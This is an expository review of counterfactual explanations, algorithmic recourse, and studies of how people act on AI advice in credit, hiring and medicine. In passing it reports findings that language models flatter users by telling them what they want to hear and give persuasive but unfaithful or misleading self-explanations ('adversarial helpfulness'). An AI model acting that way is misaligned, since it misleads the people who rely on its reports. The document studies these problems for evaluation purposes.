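Advice that changes only causes is guaranteed to remain valid if the hidden influences are different by the next decision, as a patient's mood might be on another day. It is also guaranteed to remain valid if those influences combine with the visible features in a simple way, such as by addition, so that the new record reveals as much about the person as the old one did. The degree example meets neither condition, because autonomy stays the same and a degree hides it.

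### Testing advice on retrained models

König and colleagues then simulated people following three kinds of advice: ordinary counterfactuals, causal recourse, and improvement-focused recourse, which aims at a better real outcome. They used five artificial settings and one based on American college data, where the model predicts first-year grades. Each setting had one cause feature and one effect feature. They retrained each model on data in which a third of the records came from people who had followed the advice. The table gives the change in the acceptance rate of people who followed it, in percentage points, using the individualized versions of both causal methods:

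| Setting | Counterfactual | Causal recourse | Improvement-focused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, noise added | −94 | −93 | 0 |
| Linear, noise multiplied | −85 | −85 | 0 |
| Nonlinear, noise added | −88 | −87 | 0 |
| Nonlinear, noise multiplied | −1 | −16 | 0 |
| Cubic | −98 | −98 | 0 |
| College grades | −81 | −81 | 0 |

Improvement-focused advice lost nothing in any setting, including three where the theory doesn't guarantee that result. The other two methods had severe losses in every setting except the fourth, where ordinary counterfactuals lost only one point. Telling people to change an effect is therefore dangerous, but it doesn't always backfire.

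To bring out the difference between the methods, the researchers made the effect feature easier to change than the causes, so ordinary advice always targeted it. If the causes had been easier to change, ordinary advice might have recommended them too, and the gap would have been smaller. A third is also a large share of the data. A lender that advises a few hundred people out of 100,000 would see a much weaker effect, although a popular video on how to raise a credit score could have the same influence as official advice. Even the college setting used real records only to estimate its equations, and no student acted on any advice.

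An employer that uses a language model but never trains it on its own hiring results has no such automatic process. Faked GitHub activity could keep working until recruiters noticed that the people they interviewed couldn't program, and then rewrote the model's instructions.

### Designing the model and the advice together

A lender could try to predict how people will respond before it releases a model. Avasarala and colleagues propose a method that repeats three steps:

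1. Train a scoring model.
2. Calculate how applicants would act on its advice, including the effects on their other features and on the real outcome.
3. Train the model again on the altered records, and go back to step 2 until its weights stop changing.

The result is a performatively stable model. If Risk(θ, D) is the average error of a model θ on data D, and D(θ) is the data that results from using θ, Kehrenberg and colleagues define a stable model and an optimal one as follows:

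θ_stable = the θ that minimises Risk(θ, D(θ_stable))

θ_optimal = the θ that minimises Risk(θ, D(θ))

A stable model is the best one for the data that results from its use, so retraining on that data won't change it. An optimal model has the lowest error of any model once people have responded to it, but it may not be stable and is usually much harder to find.

A borrower needs a stable model, one that retraining doesn't change, so that retraining won't overturn the advice she was given. In Avasarala and colleagues' tests on Taiwanese credit data, the retraining process settled within a few rounds. On partly artificial loan data, it never settled when people responded strongly to advice, although a version that adjusted the weights in small steps kept getting closer to a stable model. The stable models predicted better than a model that ignored people's responses, and their advantage grew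 as the responses got stronger. The mathematical guarantee of convergence covers only responses many millions of times weaker than most of those tested, so the evidence for the method comes almost entirely from the simulations.

The method also assumes a linear score and a known diagram of causes and effects, which lenders rarely have. It recommends the same change to every applicant, whether she missed approval by one point or fifty. Because it is designed to produce accurate scores, it doesn't ensure that applicants who follow the advice will reach a pass mark.

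### Who should pay when the model changes

A lender can instead keep its model and give advice with a safety margin. Upadhyay and colleagues do this by searching for a changed record x″ that minimises

the largest value, over all allowed shifts δ, of [loss of the shifted model on x″] + λ × cost(x, x″)

The loss is high when the shifted model would refuse the record, and λ sets how much the effort counts. The program finds the allowed shift that does most damage to the current advice, adjusts the advice to withstand it, and repeats. With logistic regression, the results were as follows, with the last column dividing the average effort by the share of people whose advice still worked:

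| Change in the data | Advice | Average effort | Still works | Effort per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit, corrected | Ordinary | 1.02 | 54% | 1.9 |
| | Robust | 3.13 | 94% | 3.3 |
| Business loans, over time | Ordinary | 3.57 | 31% | 11.5 |
| | Robust | 3.14 | 98% | 3.2 |
| Students, another school | Ordinary | 8.37 | 29% | 28.9 |
| | Robust | 10.88 | 67% | 16.2 |

For the business loans, robust advice was clearly better. It took slightly less effort by this measure, though nearly twice as much by another measure the researchers tried. On the German data, it tripled the effort for everyone, including the 54% who would have succeeded with the ordinary advice. In that case, a borrower who can easily reapply might reasonably prefer to risk the ordinary advice. Advice for neural networks was harder to make robust, and on the German data, 22% of the robust advice didn't work even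 on the original model.

The lender also has to decide in advance how large a shift to prepare for, and a recession could easily exceed it. A margin also offers little protection when following the advice makes the measure less reliable. If every rejected candidate posts twice as much code as the employer asked for, GitHub activity becomes an even worse sign of skill.

Robust advice requires applicants to make larger changes in case the model changes, although the lender is the one that changes it. If the lender honours its original advice instead, it bears the consequences of changing the model. Rawal and colleagues and Upadhyay and colleagues both think it essential that an institution can approve people who do everything it recommended. Pawelczyk and colleagues, one of whom worked at the German credit bureau Schufa, knew of no legal framework in 2020 for advice that a later model makes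 harder to follow. The contract that Wachter and colleagues suggested would fill that gap for a borrower whose lender offered one.

The main argument against such a promise is that the institution may end up accepting people it has good reason to refuse. The company in the degree example would have to interview 200 people to find 36 who were qualified. But those people spent two years getting degrees on its advice, when it could have worked out that most would still be unqualified, so it seems fair that it should spend some afternoons interviewing them. A company that expected to keep its promises would also have a reason to check whether its advice improves anything.

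A workable promise would need an end date and a list of what must not get worse, such as the borrower's income. It would also suit some decisions better than others. For example, an employer with few openings can promise an interview more easily than a job.

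## How people act on the reasons they are given

Most of the evidence on how people use explanations comes from volunteers who advised an imaginary friend or treated an imaginary patient. Much less comes from people deciding about their own money or health, who have more reason to hesitate.

### Advice for a friend

*Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions* (Tešić and Hahn, 2022) tested whether people mistake a claim about a model for a claim about the world, as the clinician might with her patient's blood pressure. In two experiments, 364 people in the UK and Ireland advised a friend called Tom on how to increase his salary.

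The first experiment had 93 participants in three groups. One group considered nine features that might go with higher pay. A second also read that an AI system used these features and had predicted that someone called Tom earned less than £30,000. The third read the prediction and then a counterfactual explanation for each feature, for example that the AI would have predicted at least £30,000 if Tom had owned an office plant. Everyone rated, from 0 to 100, how far they expected employees with each feature to earn more. They also rated whether they would recommend that Tom acquire it in the hope of a higher salary.

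People who read the explanations were more willing to recommend the changes than people who saw only the prediction. They were not significantly more confident that the factors are associated with higher pay, so they hadn't just decided that the AI had picked good predictors. Tešić and Hahn conclude that the explanations led people to treat the factors as causes.

The explanations made no significant difference for two factors, an advanced degree and the choice between the public and private sectors, probably because people already thought these worth recommending. The change in people's advice came from the other seven factors. Some, such as the office plant and a smart watch, seem to have nothing to do with pay. Others, such as expensive clothes and a penthouse apartment, are effect features, which people have because they earn more. The explanations therefore changed advice mainly on factors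 for which people should have ignored the explanations.

The effect was small: a person's group accounted for about 3% of the variation in ratings. That figure fits the reported test only if the analysis treated all 837 ratings as independent, although each person gave nine of them. The result is therefore probably less certain than it looks, but the second experiment, with 271 people, found the same pattern.

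Both experiments measured stated intentions. Nobody enrolled in a course or bought anything, and recommending a plant to Tom is easy. The question about the degree also told participants to assume that he had the time and money. A borrower about to empty her savings might be more skeptical.

### Following an insulin adviser

In *Evaluating XAI* (van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues, 2021), 45 people without diabetes imagined that they had type 1 diabetes and chose whether to take more or less insulin than usual in a series of situations. Each choice had a right answer, and a simulated adviser made a recommendation each time. One group got only the recommendation. Another also got a counterfactual explanation (a rule stating when the advice would have been different), and a third got two examples of past situations.

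Participants first made 18 practice choices and learned after each one whether it was right. The adviser was wrong in six of these cases. Participants then made 30 more choices without feedback. Those who got explanations followed the advice more often, even when it was wrong, and their decisions were not significantly better than those of participants who got no explanation. The increase in compliance was clear for explanations that used examples. The evidence was weaker for explanations that used rules, where the increase barely reached statistical significance after the researchers excluded one participant who had mostly ignored the advice.

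The rules described the adviser accurately, so unfaithful explanations weren't the problem. For example, the correct dose was higher above 26°C, but the adviser recommended the higher dose only above 31°C. Its advice would be wrong on a 28°C day, and a rule giving 31°C as the cutoff would accurately explain why. Participants could in principle have used such rules to work out when to overrule the adviser.

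Van der Waa and colleagues tested how well another 45 people understood an adviser that was always right. The rules helped people identify the factor behind a recommendation but did not help them predict what the adviser would recommend in new situations. People who got rules also felt they understood the adviser better. Across all participants, how well people thought they understood the adviser was almost unrelated to how well they predicted its recommendations.

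Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, found a similar gap with a simulated app that judges whether a drinker is over the legal limit to drive. After each of 40 practice cases, 127 participants saw the app's verdict. Some also saw a counterfactual explanation, such as that John would have been under the limit if he had drunk three units instead of five. Others saw a causal one, that John was over the limit because he drank five units. Everyone then predicted the verdict in 40 new cases without help. The accuracy figures cover both rounds:

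| What people saw | Correct predictions | Satisfaction score | Trust score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual explanation | 63.6% | 27.8 | 26.2 |
| Causal explanation | 61.4% | 22.8 | 20.2 |
| Verdict only | 59.0% | 25.9 | 23.1 |

Half of the drinkers were over the limit, so guessing would get about 50% right. Counterfactual explanations reduced errors by only about 11% compared with the verdict alone. They did not help people predict significantly better than causal explanations did, but people found them much more satisfying and trustworthy. A rejected borrower might likewise prefer to be told what would have got her the loan, without being much better at predicting the lender's next decision.

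Practice helped people with yes-or-no features, such as whether the drinker had a full stomach. It didn't help with body weight, units of alcohol or drinking time, whichever explanation people got. This is discouraging for advice about card debt or blood pressure, which also depends on amounts.

Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues (2022) report in *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* that researchers had proposed more than 100 methods for generating counterfactuals but had tested only about 7% of them on users. They asked people to edit misclassified pictures to show what would have led the computer to the right answer. People made larger changes than the minimal ones many algorithms look for, and their edited pictures were closer to typical examples of the right category. So people may not naturally think of an alternative that only just crosses the decision boundary.

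### When the AI misleads a clinician

The US exemption for decision-support software is based on the assumption that clinicians who can review the basis for a recommendation won't have to rely on the software. In 2023, Jabbour and colleagues tested something close to this assumption with conventional models that read medical images. According to The Hospitalist, 457 hospital clinicians in 13 states diagnosed nine patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases, and about half of the clinicians saw explanations alongside the AI's predictions.

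Some of the predictions came from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) reports that normal predictions with explanations raised clinicians' accuracy by 4.4 percentage points, while biased predictions lowered it by 11.3. Explanations did not prevent this harm, although University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* points out that the explanations showed the models relying on irrelevant information, such as low bone density. This was a good reason to reject the predictions, but the clinicians mostly failed to use it.

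A wrong AI suggestion can greatly reduce people's accuracy even when it comes without reasons. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. Researchers therefore need a comparison group that sees only the AI's answer to measure the effect of adding reasons.

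Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, included such a group. They randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 real cases either alone or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4:

| GPT-4's output | GPT-4's first diagnosis was right | Radiologists' gain over working alone | Radiologists matched GPT-4 when it was wrong |
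|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) | 25% to 31% |
| Five possible diagnoses, each with a short reason | 65% | 2.5 points (not significant) | 63% to 80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

The step-by-step reasoning helped most, and radiologists who read it were about as likely to match a wrong diagnosis as those who saw little or no explanation. This result is more encouraging than that of the insulin experiment. But GPT-4 was also right more often when it wrote out its reasoning, so some of the benefit came from better advice. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in all three formats, the reasoning had no significant effect. In a separate analysis that adjusted for GPT-4's accuracy, radiologists still did better with the reasoning.

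The last column is also weak evidence, because GPT-4 got only four to seven of the 20 cases wrong in each format. A radiologist may have matched GPT-4's wrong diagnosis because she would have made the same mistake alone. Still, a list of alternatives doesn't seem to protect doctors from a wrong first suggestion.

### Citations that seem to support a wrong answer

Many medical AI tools now cite sources, with or without giving their reasoning. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) studied 46 dermatology physicians using CORA, a tool that ran on Meta's Llama 4 Scout. The physicians answered each question alone, then saw CORA's answer and citations, judged whether each citation supported the answer, and could change their own answer.

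Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones, so the tool did much more good than harm. Whether they switched depended heavily on the citations:

| Situation | A citation seemed to support CORA | No citation did |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: switched to CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Physician right, CORA wrong: gave up the right answer | 15 of 23 (65%) | 2 of 25 (8%) |

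The second row has few cases, and Chanda and colleagues did not randomly vary how well the citations supported the answers. Physicians who already leaned towards CORA's answer may have been more likely to think its sources supported it. No group saw the answers without citations, so the study can't show how much the citations persuaded people and how much the answers did.

Neither experiment tested whether the model's reasons were faithful. As in the Nairobi clinics, the doctors could check only the medical advice.

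Explanations can also help people reject a wrong answer. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension* (2025) studied members of the public reading radiology reports. In some cases when the reader and the AI had both been wrong, the AI's explanation led the reader to the right answer.

Herrewijnen and colleagues nevertheless cite several studies in which people found language models' self-explanations persuasive when the answers were wrong. They mention the term "adversarial helpfulness" for explanations that make an incorrect prediction look correct. They also suggest that a medical model should present the evidence for and against several diagnoses and leave the choice to the doctor. Spitzer and colleagues' results are a reason to test that format carefully. Radiologists in their study matched GPT-4's mistakes most often when it gave a similar list, which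 ranked five diagnoses and included only reasons in favor of each.

### Warnings, practice and training

In Tešić and Hahn's second experiment, half of the participants also saw a note saying that AI systems learn correlations, and that a factor correlated with higher pay does not necessarily cause it. For participants who got explanations, the note added that the explanations described these correlations.

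The note made readers of the explanations less willing to recommend the changes to Tom. Tešić and Hahn report a p-value of 0.01 for this difference but not its size in points. The p-value means that a gap this large would be unlikely if the note had no effect. If they again treated each of the roughly 800 ratings as independent, the p-value implies, as a rough estimate, that a randomly chosen rating from the group without the note would be higher than one from the group with it about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if the note had no effect.

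The explanations had raised recommendations only a little, so even that small reduction brought them down to about the level among people who had seen only the AI's prediction. But the note did not entirely remove the AI's influence. People who read both the explanations and the note still differed significantly from people who had never heard about the AI, according to comparisons in the appendix to Tešić and Hahn's preprint.

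A lender could easily add a note like this to every letter. But the warning is only that the suggested change may not improve the real outcome. Someone reading a language model's self-explanation also needs to know that the change may not alter the model's decision, and Tešić and Hahn did not test a warning about that.

In the insulin study, participants saw the AI adviser give wrong advice in a third of the practice cases, but explanations still made them more likely to follow it afterwards. On average, they estimated that it was right about 75% of the time, when the true figure was 67%.

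Training may not be enough to protect doctors from wrong advice either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial with doctors who had already learned how to work with AI. They diagnosed six cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT's suggestions. For half of the doctors, the suggestions contained deliberate errors in three cases. According to a newsletter by Patel, those doctors averaged 73.3% accuracy, compared with 84.9% for doctors who got suggestions without errors. The trial didn't vary whether the advice came with reasons, so it measures the danger of wrong advice more than the danger of explanations.

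### What borrowers did after seeing their scores

The largest field experiment on credit concerns a score more than the reasons for it. In *Does Knowing Your FICO Score Change Financial Behavior?*, Homonoff, O'Brien and Sussman (2021) studied over 400,000 customers of Sallie Mae, a US student-loan company. The company gave customers free access to their FICO Score, a widely used American credit score, and the researchers randomly chose which customers would get messages about it.

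*Study shows Sallie Mae customers who check credit score* (Delaware Business Now, 2018) reports that customers who got quarterly emails were 65% more likely to look at their credit scores. They also made fewer late payments, and their scores rose. These were real borrowers managing their own debts, and paying on time is itself an improvement, not only a way to get accepted for a loan. With so many people in the experiment, though, even a very small change could be statistically significant.

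The emails may have worked without anyone finding out why a score was low. In a survey, customers who got them were less likely to overestimate their scores, so some may have paid more promptly after learning their credit was worse than they thought. An email from a lender every three months may also have reminded people that a payment was due.

Some borrowers probably did see reasons. Sallie Mae's slides about its score service include messages such as "You owe too much on revolving accounts", a category that includes credit cards. Another message told people they had too few of these accounts. Homonoff and colleagues reported in a 2018 draft that customers who got the emails were more likely to have at least one revolving account.

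That result would make sense if people had opened a card because they had read that they had too few, or because they had seen a good score and decided it was worth applying. To separate these explanations, the researchers would have had to show some borrowers the score alone and others the same score with its reasons. Even then, the experiment would have tested messages from a conventional scoring model, not self-explanations.

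### The missing field study

A trial in real clinics suggests that doctors may not behave there as they do in experiments. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (2026), patients used a chatbot before seeing a specialist. The researchers compared physicians' notes from consultations with and without the chatbot and found no significant differences in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. If the physicians had been copying the chatbot's assessments, the notes should have differed. But the trial did not test explanations, and it could have missed occasional copying.

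None of these studies follows people who acted on a language model's self-explanation to see what the next decision or the real outcome was. The radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' study read a language model's reasons but did not treat anyone. Sallie Mae's customers changed how they handled real debts, but they did so in response to a conventional score. Herrewijnen and colleagues want researchers to judge self-explanations by whether people can act on them, but offer only preliminary ideas for measuring this.

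A lender could run the missing study by randomly sending rejected applicants either its usual notice or a counterfactual explanation that it had already tested on its model. It would record what people in each group changed, how many got a loan when they reapplied, and how many repaid it. To learn about self-explanations, the lender would need a third group that received the language model's own untested explanation. It might reasonably refuse to include that group, since some of those applicants would probably spend months on a change that made no difference.

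## A worked audit and the alternatives to trusting the explanation

A lender can test its model's suggestions on past refusals to see whether they work before sending any to applicants. The lender in this example and its figures are invented. It uses a language model to decide on applications and is considering using the same model to tell refused applicants what to change. Published success rates vary too much by model and task to show whether this lender's suggestions would work. Kalyvas and colleagues conclude that reliability "should be empirically validated rather than assumed".

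### Testing 100 refusals

The lender draws 100 refusals at random from the past three months and resubmits each one unchanged. If the model now approves an application, the lender replaces it in the sample, because that applicant needs a new decision more than advice. The lender then asks the model what each of the 100 applicants should change, using the exact wording it plans to use with real applicants. Finally, it makes those changes to the applications and reruns them in new conversations.

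Of the 100 suggestions, 40 reverse the refusal, 48 leave it in place, and 12, such as "strengthen your credit profile", are too vague to enter on a form. The lender should count the vague ones as failures, since an applicant couldn't use them either. Leaving them out would raise the success rate from 40% to 45%. With only 100 cases, the success rate for all the lender's refusals could plausibly be from about 31% to 50% (a 95% interval).

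The average may hide people for whom the advice almost never works. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, Arunkumar V (2026) had 20 language models explain denials under seven sets of written rules, including those for US food aid, public housing and student aid. A rule system made each decision, so the models were not explaining their own decisions. In one case, a family had assets above the public housing limit and owned a suitable home, either of which was enough to bar it. A Gemma model's explanation mentioned only the assets. If the family brought its assets under the limit and reapplied, it would be denied again because of the home.

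When Arunkumar V asked for every rule behind a denial, the smaller open models named enough facts to make approval possible in 90% of cases with two reasons, but only 43% of those with four or more. The lender should therefore report results separately for applicants with one reason for denial and applicants with several.

### Choosing comparisons

Whether 40% is good depends on what else the lender could have told people. It tests three alternatives on the same 100 applications:

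| Changes tested | Decisions reversed |
|---|---|
| The model's own suggestions | 40 |
| Random improvements of the same size | 18 |
| Suggestions from a different language model | 34 |
| Changes found by a search program | 85 |

The lender makes random changes to the same number of inputs as the suggested changes, and moves them the same total distance. It moves each input in the direction most people would consider better, because the suggested changes would too easily outperform random ones that included cuts in income.

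Even a sensible random comparison can be too easy to beat. Arunkumar V compared each explanation with the same number of facts chosen at random from the application, and every model beat the random selection. But when the random selection came only from facts that counted against the applicant, it beat all 11 smaller open models, by as much as 26 percentage points, and the five frontier models roughly matched it. The smaller models' explanations probably focused on one reason, while a random selection tends to cover several.

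The second language model sees the application and the refusal but not the first model's explanation. If its suggestions work as often as the first model's, the first model may be giving general advice about credit and not describing its own decisions. Here the first model's suggestions worked for six more people, but the lender should also compare the results for each application. Both models' suggestions worked for 28 people, only the first model's for 12, and only the second model's for six. If neither model were better, a split at least as uneven as 12 to six would occur about 24% of the time, so the audit provides little evidence of self-knowledge. Mayne, Kang and colleagues did find a small advantage for self-explanations, but they had thousands of cases.

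The search shows that at least 45 people had a change that would have worked but that the model didn't suggest. The other 15 may have no way to get approved, although only a program that tries every permitted combination could prove it.

### Following the 40 successes

The lender now rewrites the 40 successful applications to include the side effects of following the advice, such as lower savings after paying off a card. It also asks the applicants whether they could make the change. After this step, 36 of the 40 (90%) remain.

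Next, it runs those 36 through the model version it plans to introduce in six months, which approves 29 of them, or about 80%. A lender without a new version ready could instead generate advice from last year's model and test it on this year's. The chance that a suggestion survives all three steps is

0.40 × 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.288, or about 29%

The lender has to measure each rate only on the suggestions that passed the previous step. If it tested all 100 suggestions on the new version and multiplied by the resulting pass rate, it could get the wrong answer, because the steps aren't independent. For instance, changes that people can manage are often small, and small changes are often the first to fail when a model is retrained.

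### Is the change worth making?

Suppose a loan is worth $2,000 to an applicant, after allowing for the chance that she defaults. With a 28.8% chance of success, following the advice is worth an average of $576 to her. On average, she gains $76 if the effort costs her $500 and loses $124 if it costs $700.

These calculations assume that she bears the full cost whether or not she gets the loan, and that the change does nothing else for her. Neither is quite true of card debt, because paying off $500 leaves her owing $500 less. Her real cost is what she gave up to find the money, minus the interest she saves.

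The $76 is also much less certain than it looks. If the first success rate is really 31%, the advice is worth $446 and a $500 effort loses money. If it is 50%, the advice is worth $720 and even the $700 effort pays. The lender would have to sample roughly 550 refusals to be reasonably sure that overall success is above 25%, the break-even point for a $500 effort. An average gain is also little help to someone who can't afford to lose $500, since she has a 71% chance of getting nothing for it.

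Testing her own application would help her far more than a bigger sample. Suppose the lender reruns it with the suggested change, the model approves it, and she knows she can make the change without side effects that matter. Then only the risk from the new version remains. Her chance is about 80%, and the advice is worth $1,600, which clearly justifies a $700 effort. If the rerun fails, she hasn't spent the $700.

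### The same sum for a patient

Changing a patient's rating helps him only if the rating controls his access to care. Otherwise, none of the three rates is relevant to his decision, which should depend on how much the treatment helps people like him, how often it harms them, and how much of a burden it is.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a blood pressure treatment given to 1,000 men for ten years prevents 30 heart attacks and causes 20 serious falls. The 60-year-old man and his doctor decide to count a heart attack as 5 units of harm, a fall as 2, and ten years of daily tablets as 0.05 for each man who takes them. The treatment then prevents 150 units of harm and causes 90 (40 from falls and 50 from the tablets), which leaves a benefit of 60. If it prevented only 15 heart attacks, the total would be −15 and he would be better off without it.

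The doctor needs trials to get those numbers. Even if rerunning the patient's record through the model gave a perfect result, she could still choose a drug as harmful as torcetrapib. A failed loan application usually wastes the borrower's effort, but a failed treatment can leave the patient worse off, so a 29% chance of success could be a reasonable gamble for the borrower and a terrible one for the patient.

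An audit of the explanations is still useful to a hospital choosing software. If most suggested changes don't alter the rating, doctors shouldn't use the explanations to understand the rating.

### Who can run each check

The lender can do the most, but it can't do everything:

| Question | Lender | Outside auditor | Applicant with no access to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the change reverse the decision? | Reruns the application | Reruns it, if the lender allows queries | Asks for the result of a rerun |
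| What did the explanation leave out? | Changes other inputs and reruns | Does the same, with enough queries | Asks what else could still block approval |
| Can she make the change, and what moves with it? | Knows only what is on file | Can rule out changes nobody could make | Knows her own situation best |
| Does the real outcome improve? | Has repayment records | Needs those records | Looks for independent evidence |
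| Will the advice hold? | Tests the next version | Needs both versions | Asks for a written promise |

An auditor should choose the sample. If the lender picks the 100 refusals, it can pick people who narrowly missed approval, for whom almost any improvement would work.

Applicants are in a stronger position when the rules are public, as they are for US food aid and public housing. Arunkumar V gave three language models the rules, the facts of a case and an explanation of the decision, and asked them to rate the explanation. When asked whether the reasons were correct, the models gave 84% to 89% of explanations one of the top two scores out of five, and these scores hardly separated helpful explanations from useless ones. The models were also asked whether changing exactly the facts cited in the explanation would lead to approval. On this question, the best model, GPT-6 Luna, rated an explanation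 that could lead to approval above one that couldn't about 97% of the time. The weakest, Qwen3.8 27B, did so only 67% of the time.

The family with the house could therefore paste the published rules and its own details into a strong model and ask, "If we change only this, will we qualify?" That doesn't work for a rejected borrower, because no chatbot has access to her lender's model.

### Searching for changes and showing only those that pass

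The search program in the audit reversed more than twice as many decisions as the model's suggestions, so the obvious alternative is to run a search instead of asking the model. *Agentic Search for Counterfactual Recourse under Fixed LLM Budgets* (Tabei, 2026) combines the two. A language model proposes five sets of changes at a time. Ordinary code discards any that break the limits, for example by changing age or more than five inputs, and the decision model scores the rest. The results then guide the next proposals.

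Tabei tested this on conventional scoring models with 400 people from four datasets, and compared it with DiCE:

| | Tabei's method | DiCE |
|---|---|---|
| People with at least one working change | 395 | 398 |
| Distinct working changes per person | 75 | 21 |
| Times the decision model scored a candidate, per person | 127 | 10,000 |
| Language model calls per person | 30 | 0 |
| Search time per person | 232 seconds | 1 second |

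For a lender with a conventional model, DiCE looks like the better choice because it is far faster and its suggestions changed fewer inputs. But when a language model makes the decisions, each of those 10,000 scorings requires a call to that model. DiCE returned nothing when Tabei limited it to 1,000 scorings. A search that needs 127 scorings could be practical, though it may not find changes as easily for a language model.

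Feedback also helps when the input is free text, such as a cover letter. *iFlip* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026) has a language model revise its edit over several rounds, using feedback such as the classifier's confidence and the words that influenced it. This balanced making edits that worked with keeping them small better than three existing methods did. The invented lender could more simply ask its model for three suggestions per applicant. If each had an independent 40% chance of working, at least one would work for 78% of applicants. The real figure would be lower, because the suggestions tend to fail for the same applicants.

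Searching a language model for changes that lead to approval can turn up some that worked only by luck. If the lender tries 100 useless changes and each has a 5% chance of getting an approval by luck, the chance that at least one succeeds is more than 99%. The lender therefore has to rerun every successful change several times before showing it to anyone.

With that precaution, a search shows whether the change reverses today's decision when the rest of the application stays the same, even if the explanation omitted something. It doesn't show whether the rest will stay the same. Budde and colleagues consider counterfactuals without a causal model mainly useful for auditing, and a list of 75 ways to get approved may not include one that makes the borrower more likely to repay. Tabei also warns that a search for the smallest change can exploit quirks of the model and find a meaningless change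 that crosses the decision boundary.

A search can also look for changes that will still work if the lender replaces its model before the applicant's next decision. *ElliCE* (Turbal, Voitsitska and Semenova, 2026) searches for changes that work on a whole range of models almost as accurate as the lender's. This protects applicants only if the lender's next model falls within that range.

### Letting a language model write the letter

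A tested change might reach the lender as a row of figures, which a language model can turn into a readable letter. Herrewijnen and colleagues recommend this use because the model only has to put a reliable explanation into words, not identify why the decision was made. They warn that the model may leave things out or invent causes.

Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, measured how often that happens. They gave five models the output of SHAP, which estimates how much each input contributed to a decision, for 400 unfavourable decisions about credit, jobs and education. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, correctly described whether an input had helped or hurt the applicant 98.6% of the time. GPT-4o mini was correct 71% of the time and Ministral 14B 76%.

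Most of the mistakes presented something in the applicant's favour as a reason for the refusal. In data on Saudi employees, having one to five years of experience always counted in a person's favour, but GPT-4o mini described it as counting against them in 37 of 39 cases, because it treated more experience as better. More women than men had one to five years of experience, so the model described the most important input correctly for 37% of women and 70% of men. Hiding people's sex from the model doesn't fix this error, since their work history triggers it.

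Telling a model which facts need to change doesn't guarantee a usable letter either. Arunkumar V gave three small models the smallest set of facts whose change would lead to approval. Their advice, followed exactly as written, worked in only 30% to 69% of cases. The prompt listed the facts and their current values but not the target values, so the models had to work those out. A lender should give the model the target values too.

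It can then check the letter in five steps:

1. Have a second model list every factor, direction and figure in the letter, without showing it the original explanation.
2. Use ordinary code to compare that list with the original.
3. Mark every sentence that gives a cause, such as "your balances show that you are struggling to repay".
4. Delete any cause that the computed explanation doesn't contain.
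5. Have another model fill in a new application using only the letter, and run it.

*An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) automates the first two steps. Van den Bulck and colleagues checked 100 of their extractions by hand and found 94 entirely correct. *How good is my story?* (2024) points out that a SHAP table contains nothing to check the added causes against, so the lender should delete them. The last step comes from *Using LLMs for Explaining Sets of Counterfactual Examples to Final Users* (2024), which used it to test whether a text still contained what a reader would need.

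The lender can also have a model check the whole letter, but the accuracy of the check depends on which model it picks. *A Two-Stage LLM Framework for Accessible and Verified XAI Explanations* (Mermigkis, Metaxakis and colleagues, 2026) found errors in 22% to 41% of the explanations that three open models wrote. The best checker, Qwen3 30B, judged 95% of one model's explanations correctly. DeepSeek-R1 14B judged 76% of the same set correctly, slightly less than it would have scored by approving every explanation. The checkers sent faulty explanations back for revision and eventually accepted nearly all of them, but their acceptance doesn't prove that the revised explanations were correct.

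A well-written explanation may not help the reader decide anything. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, tested fluent explanations of electricity forecasts on five tasks, using two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, as the readers. The explanations didn't improve the models' accuracy on any task, but they raised the models' confidence and made them worse at detecting unreliable forecasts.

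To report a single tested change, the lender may be able to use a fixed sentence instead of a language model: "We would have approved this application on 3 March if your card balances had been $1,200 or less and nothing else had changed." However it is written, a letter that perfectly describes a SHAP table still won't show the applicant whether any change would get her approved, whether she can make it, whether it would improve her finances or how long the offer will last.

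### Self-explanations as arguments

Herrewijnen and colleagues also propose that people read a self-explanation as an argument and judge it on its merits, which doesn't require it to describe the model's decision correctly. A doctor would treat a model's case for and against each diagnosis this way. Different models could generate arguments for different answers, which might stop a group from settling on one too early.

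They start by doubting that self-explanations can be faithful. They argue that a model has no access to the process that produced its answer, that asking for an explanation can change the answer, and that models tend to tell people what they want to hear. They also distrust many of the tests, because a model may use what it already knows to keep calling a review positive after researchers remove every positive word, and because deleting a comma can change its answer. The small advantage that Mayne, Kang and colleagues found for self-explanations is some evidence against the first claim, but not enough to make it safe to rely on an individual explanation.

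An argument can be good regardless of what produced it. If a model's output lists a patient's swollen feet as a possible side effect of his heart drug, the doctor can check the drug's label and the date he started taking it without knowing why the model produced that suggestion.

Herrewijnen and colleagues also hold that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. They want self-explanations to be both faithful and useful, but doubt that anyone can establish faithfulness. These positions are compatible only if the person acts on evidence she has checked herself and uses the explanation just to decide where to look. That takes expertise and time, and their paper reports no experiment showing that doctors would do it. They accept that self-explanations are not enough when a model makes high-stakes decisions on its own.

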